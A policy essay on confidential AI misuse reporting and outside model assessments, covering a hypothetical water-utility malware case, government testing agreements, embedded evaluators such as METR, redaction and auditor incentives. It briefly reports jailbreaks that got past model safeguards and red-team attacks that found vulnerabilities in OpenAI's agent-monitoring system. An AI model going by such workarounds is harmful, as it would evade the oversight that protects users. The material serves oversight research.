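No shared database of AI threats exists, so the steps below describe how one could work. Suppose developer A finds that four accounts used its model to write malware for the controllers that run pumps at water utilities. The model refused most requests, but a jailbreak got some through. The account logs include malicious addresses, payment details and the names of employees at two utilities.

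On the first day, A's security team submits a short report with a contact name. The host gives the report a case number and stores the contact name separately, where only two analysts can see it. Software removes the employees' names but keeps the utilities' names, because someone has to warn the utilities. An analyst calls A, confirms that the malware works, and asks for the jailbreak prompts.

On the second day, the host calls the two utilities and alerts other utilities through the water sector's ISAC. The alert describes the malware, lists the addresses to block and explains how to check a controller for tampering. It mentions that the attackers used AI but does not name a model. Other developers receive a description of the jailbreak and compare their banned accounts with A's through private set intersection. One of them, B, finds that it has banned two of the same four customers.

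| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The two analysts | The whole report, including A's contact | The employees' names |
| Water utilities | Malware signature, addresses and instructions | The jailbreak, the accounts and A's name |
| B | The jailbreak and the two matching accounts | A's other accounts |
| Federal investigators | Attackers' accounts, payment details and intended victims | The description of how A's safeguards failed |
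| AI regulators | The annual statistic | The report |
| The public | The annual statistic | The report |

The comparison reveals a match to both sides, so B now knows that A had the same two customers and can easily guess that A wrote the report. The host can't prevent this, so A relies on an agreement that B will not use the information to win over A's clients. Investigators will also learn A's name if they need to ask it for the original logs. A is then no longer anonymous to them and relies on the use limit for protection.

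A's legal protection would depend on the kind of misuse. If the 2015 Act were in force and the channel qualified, the Act would protect most of this report but very little of a report about a pathogen. The host would also have no existing equivalent of the water ISAC to pass on a warning about a pathogen.

Within two weeks, one utility finds the malware on a controller and removes it. The host tells A about this and about a filter change that B used to block the jailbreak. The addresses expire a month after their last use. When investigators close the case, the host deletes A's contact details and keeps a record of the type of misuse, the sector, the quarter and the outcome.

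At the end of the year, the host publishes that developers reported 14 attempts to use AI against utilities and that 5 led someone to find an intrusion. It publishes these figures only because four developers contributed and none supplied more than half of the reports. If A and B had been the only contributors, each could have subtracted its own reports from the total to learn how many the other had filed. To prevent this, the host would have combined the figures for utilities with those for hospitals and transport, which would have told the public less about the threat to its water.

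## How joint assessments by companies and governments can be built

In a joint assessment, a company lets a government body or another outside party test its model or read its internal records. It cannot fully control what they find, whereas it decides what to write when it reports to a database. In 2026, staff from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI presumably did not know about these, so it could not have reported them.

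Outside assessors also see things they were not looking for, such as training methods and unreleased products, and a promise of confidentiality has to cover those too. But companies invite assessors partly to reassure the public, which a secret result can't do. Confidentiality terms that make a company more willing to open its files can therefore make the result less convincing to the public.

### Government access before release

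Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process for models with strong hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to develop classified benchmarks for those abilities and a threshold above which the director of the NSA can designate a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early.

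The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, so a developer could offer only two days. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

The order calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These topics cover most of developers' concerns, but agencies have to write the terms. The order leaves open whether the NSA may break into foreign networks with a model it is testing, and whether an agency may act on a test result it dislikes.

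Section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, but it leaves agencies' powers under other laws in place. A developer would want the use limit to prevent its test results from leading to another shutdown like the one in June, but the government would probably refuse to give up that power in an emergency.

Classification stops developers from training their models to pass the benchmarks. It may also stop a developer from learning much about its own model, because the government shares assessments only "as appropriate". Companies share more when they get something useful back, so the government should give a few engineers at each developer security clearances to read the full results.

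Goryachev wrote in a personal blog that the framework was finished by early August, that four companies had reviewed it, and that it was entirely voluntary. The government does not appear to have published the confidentiality terms, the names of participating companies or the number of models it has tested. The 2015 Act would protect few of the results, and a developer that wants compensation for a leak would need a contract.

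### Government testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was testing models before the order. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, and OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the British government is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. Neither institute can fine a developer, so a company worried about penalties has less reason to fear sharing information with them, much as pilots have less reason to fear reporting safety problems to NASA than to the FAA.

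In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private laboratories including METR. It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings most readers see. It does let outside teams use their own methods, which makes it harder to steer them toward a favorable result.

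Government testers have found security flaws that companies missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The institutes have also published unflattering results. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. About a month after the release, they reported that publicly known jailbreaks had defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests.

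Access under these agreements depends on the company's continued goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. According to the theory of unraveling, refusing a test that everyone expects should hurt a developer. Anthropic got a critical headline, but evidently that was not enough to change its decision.

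The relationship continued after the refusal, and the institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, as it described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office, the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". This could be true even if the institute has not tested some of them. Publishing which models each institute had tested, and for how many days, would make refusals easier to see without revealing secrets.

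Tests are harder to keep confidential when several governments take part. If each of ten governments independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one would leak would be about 18 percent. When a network of national institutes ran its first joint exercise in 2024, it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so no company had to trust the whole group with an unreleased model.

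One institute could instead test the model and send the others only its results. The institutes would need to agree on methods first, or one institute's scores would mean little to the others. The British institute plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so that governments can discuss them there.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now get longer access than section 3 offers the government. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff use company equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive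 information, but it decides which passages belong in those categories.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for the government and can demand records, and American rules generally forbid banks from publishing the examiners' findings. METR has no power to demand anything, but it can tell the public what it thinks.

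In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

| Arrangement | What the outsider gets | Who publishes | What the company controls |
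|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3 of the order | A covered model for up to 30 days | No public report required | Whether to take part |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | METR | Redactions in preset categories |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access within an agreed scope | The assessors | Redactions, and requests for delay |
| METR's early 2026 assessment of several developers | Their best internal models and nonpublic information | METR | Approval of any nonpublic information |

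The last arrangement comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR also wrote each developer a private report. An approval rule is more restrictive than a right to redact, because a company that must approve each nonpublic fact can keep a fact secret by doing nothing. With only a right to redact, it has to request the cut and may have to justify it.

### What redaction costs the reader

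METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows the benefits of deep access and the drawbacks of redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

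Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers can see that METR's benchmark analysis gives a rate of progress 1.9 times the old one, or 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. A year would bring almost 23 months of progress at the old pace under the first figure and about 17 under the second. METR suggested that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. It might well help readers choose between the two figures,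 and without it they have to trust METR.

Redaction is not always this damaging. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone. For many safety questions, a company can remove dangerous instructions and leave the evidence. It is much harder to separate sensitive details from evidence about the speed of research. A chart of how much computing each new technique had saved would show how fast Anthropic was improving, but it would also show rivals which techniques to copy.

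The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right to disclose, readers might have assumed that the thin public evidence was all METR had.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which readers of the public version could not do. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated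 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's assessment on November 27. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

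Byrne replied with a direct offer of confidentiality in return for disclosure. If Anthropic refuses again, either it fears something other than publication or it does not believe the promise. It would have some reason for doubt, since in 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Byrne's committee could offer to have two members and an adviser read the report at Anthropic's office without taking copies. That would lower the risk of a leak and still give legislators some check on METR's judgment.

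### The White House accord

AI companies made broader promises of outside scrutiny in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

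The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. That is acceptable if the auditors spend January getting to know the company, but a contract signed in December could set a scope that is too narrow for the standards. Each company's contract should require the scope to be reopened in February.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that auditors need clear claims to check, and AI companies seldom make structured claims about the risk of losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. An auditor can check whether the right person approved a release, but an opinion that a model is safe would rest on judgment that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra would rather make the evidence itself public. This is persuasive for alignment tests and incident data, but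 less so for a jailbreak that still works.

The accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative among polluting factories in India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

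Assigning AI evaluators at random would be difficult because so few are qualified, but paying them centrally would not be. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It could afford this because it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which smaller evaluators could not count on doing. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

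### Choosing the terms

| Choice | A company will open up more if | The public will trust the result more if |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It can exclude subjects | The assessor sets the questions |
| Access | Records stay on its own computers | The assessor can repeat the tests elsewhere |
| Publication | It approves the text | The assessor needs no approval |
| Redaction | It decides what to cut | Someone independent decides, and cuts expire |
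| Regulators | They never see the private version | They see all of it |

A right to publish findings does not help if the company ends an inquiry before it produces any. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, but it could report that Anthropic had dropped the check. An agreement should list the questions at the start and guarantee the assessor's right to announce any that the company withdraws.

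Keeping records on the company's computers is a reasonable concession, because an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But when assessors work on company machines, the company may be able to watch what they read.

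Repeating a test is harder. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that it may require a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which developers guard closely. Solaiman also warned that testing a model alone can miss what it does as part of an agent, because the surrounding software affects its abilities. A second assessor could repeat the most important tests inside the company, using the full agent. That would take up the developer's time but would not require another copy of its model.

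The assessor should control publication. METR (2026) publicly said in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR deeper access a few months later. But METR acknowledges that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a smaller evaluator with one large client would have more to lose.

A company needs time to review a draft, perhaps 30 days, after which the assessor should be free to publish. Longer delays make sense for unpatched flaws, with a deadline such as CERT/CC's 45 days. Without a deadline, a company can block publication by repeatedly asking for more time.

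Redactions need stated grounds and, like the restrictions on a database entry, an end date. A training secret loses value as rivals catch up, so the company could be required to restore the redacted text after a year unless it showed that release would still do harm. Personal information might never need to be released. A company is badly placed to judge its own claims of commercial harm, so a reviewer acceptable to both sides should settle disputes.

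Where a company insists on deciding for itself what to redact, the assessor should at least be able to criticize the redactions. For example, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and its review judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

Candor and public trust conflict most over what regulators are allowed to learn. A developer that expects its regulator to read everything will show an assessor less. But people have more reason to accept evidence they can't see if somebody accountable to them has seen it. One compromise is to give the unredacted report to a testing body such as CAISI, which could publicly confirm that the evidence supports the conclusions but would be barred from passing the report to enforcement agencies. The agreement would need an exception for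 imminent danger to life, narrow enough that a developer could predict when it would apply.

### Staff who speak to assessors

Assessors depend on what employees tell them, because an engineer can explain which warnings a company left out of its documents. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

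On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

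Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to talk to an assessor and still send it a file that company rules prohibit sharing. OpenAI has not published what the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable policy or punished candor. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This is plausible under either account, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably share less than the rules permit.

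The law offers these employees little help. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but private evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients it lists.

An assessment agreement could fill the gap. Before the work begins, the company would give its staff a short list of subjects they may not discuss and permission to answer any other question within the agreed scope. Assessors could interview employees without a manager or company lawyer in the room. The company could also adopt the FAA's 1979 distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations by pilots. If an engineer mentioned a forbidden detail by mistake, the engineer would report it, the assessor would delete it, and nobody would lose a job. This protection would not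 cover an engineer who knowingly passed training secrets to a rival.
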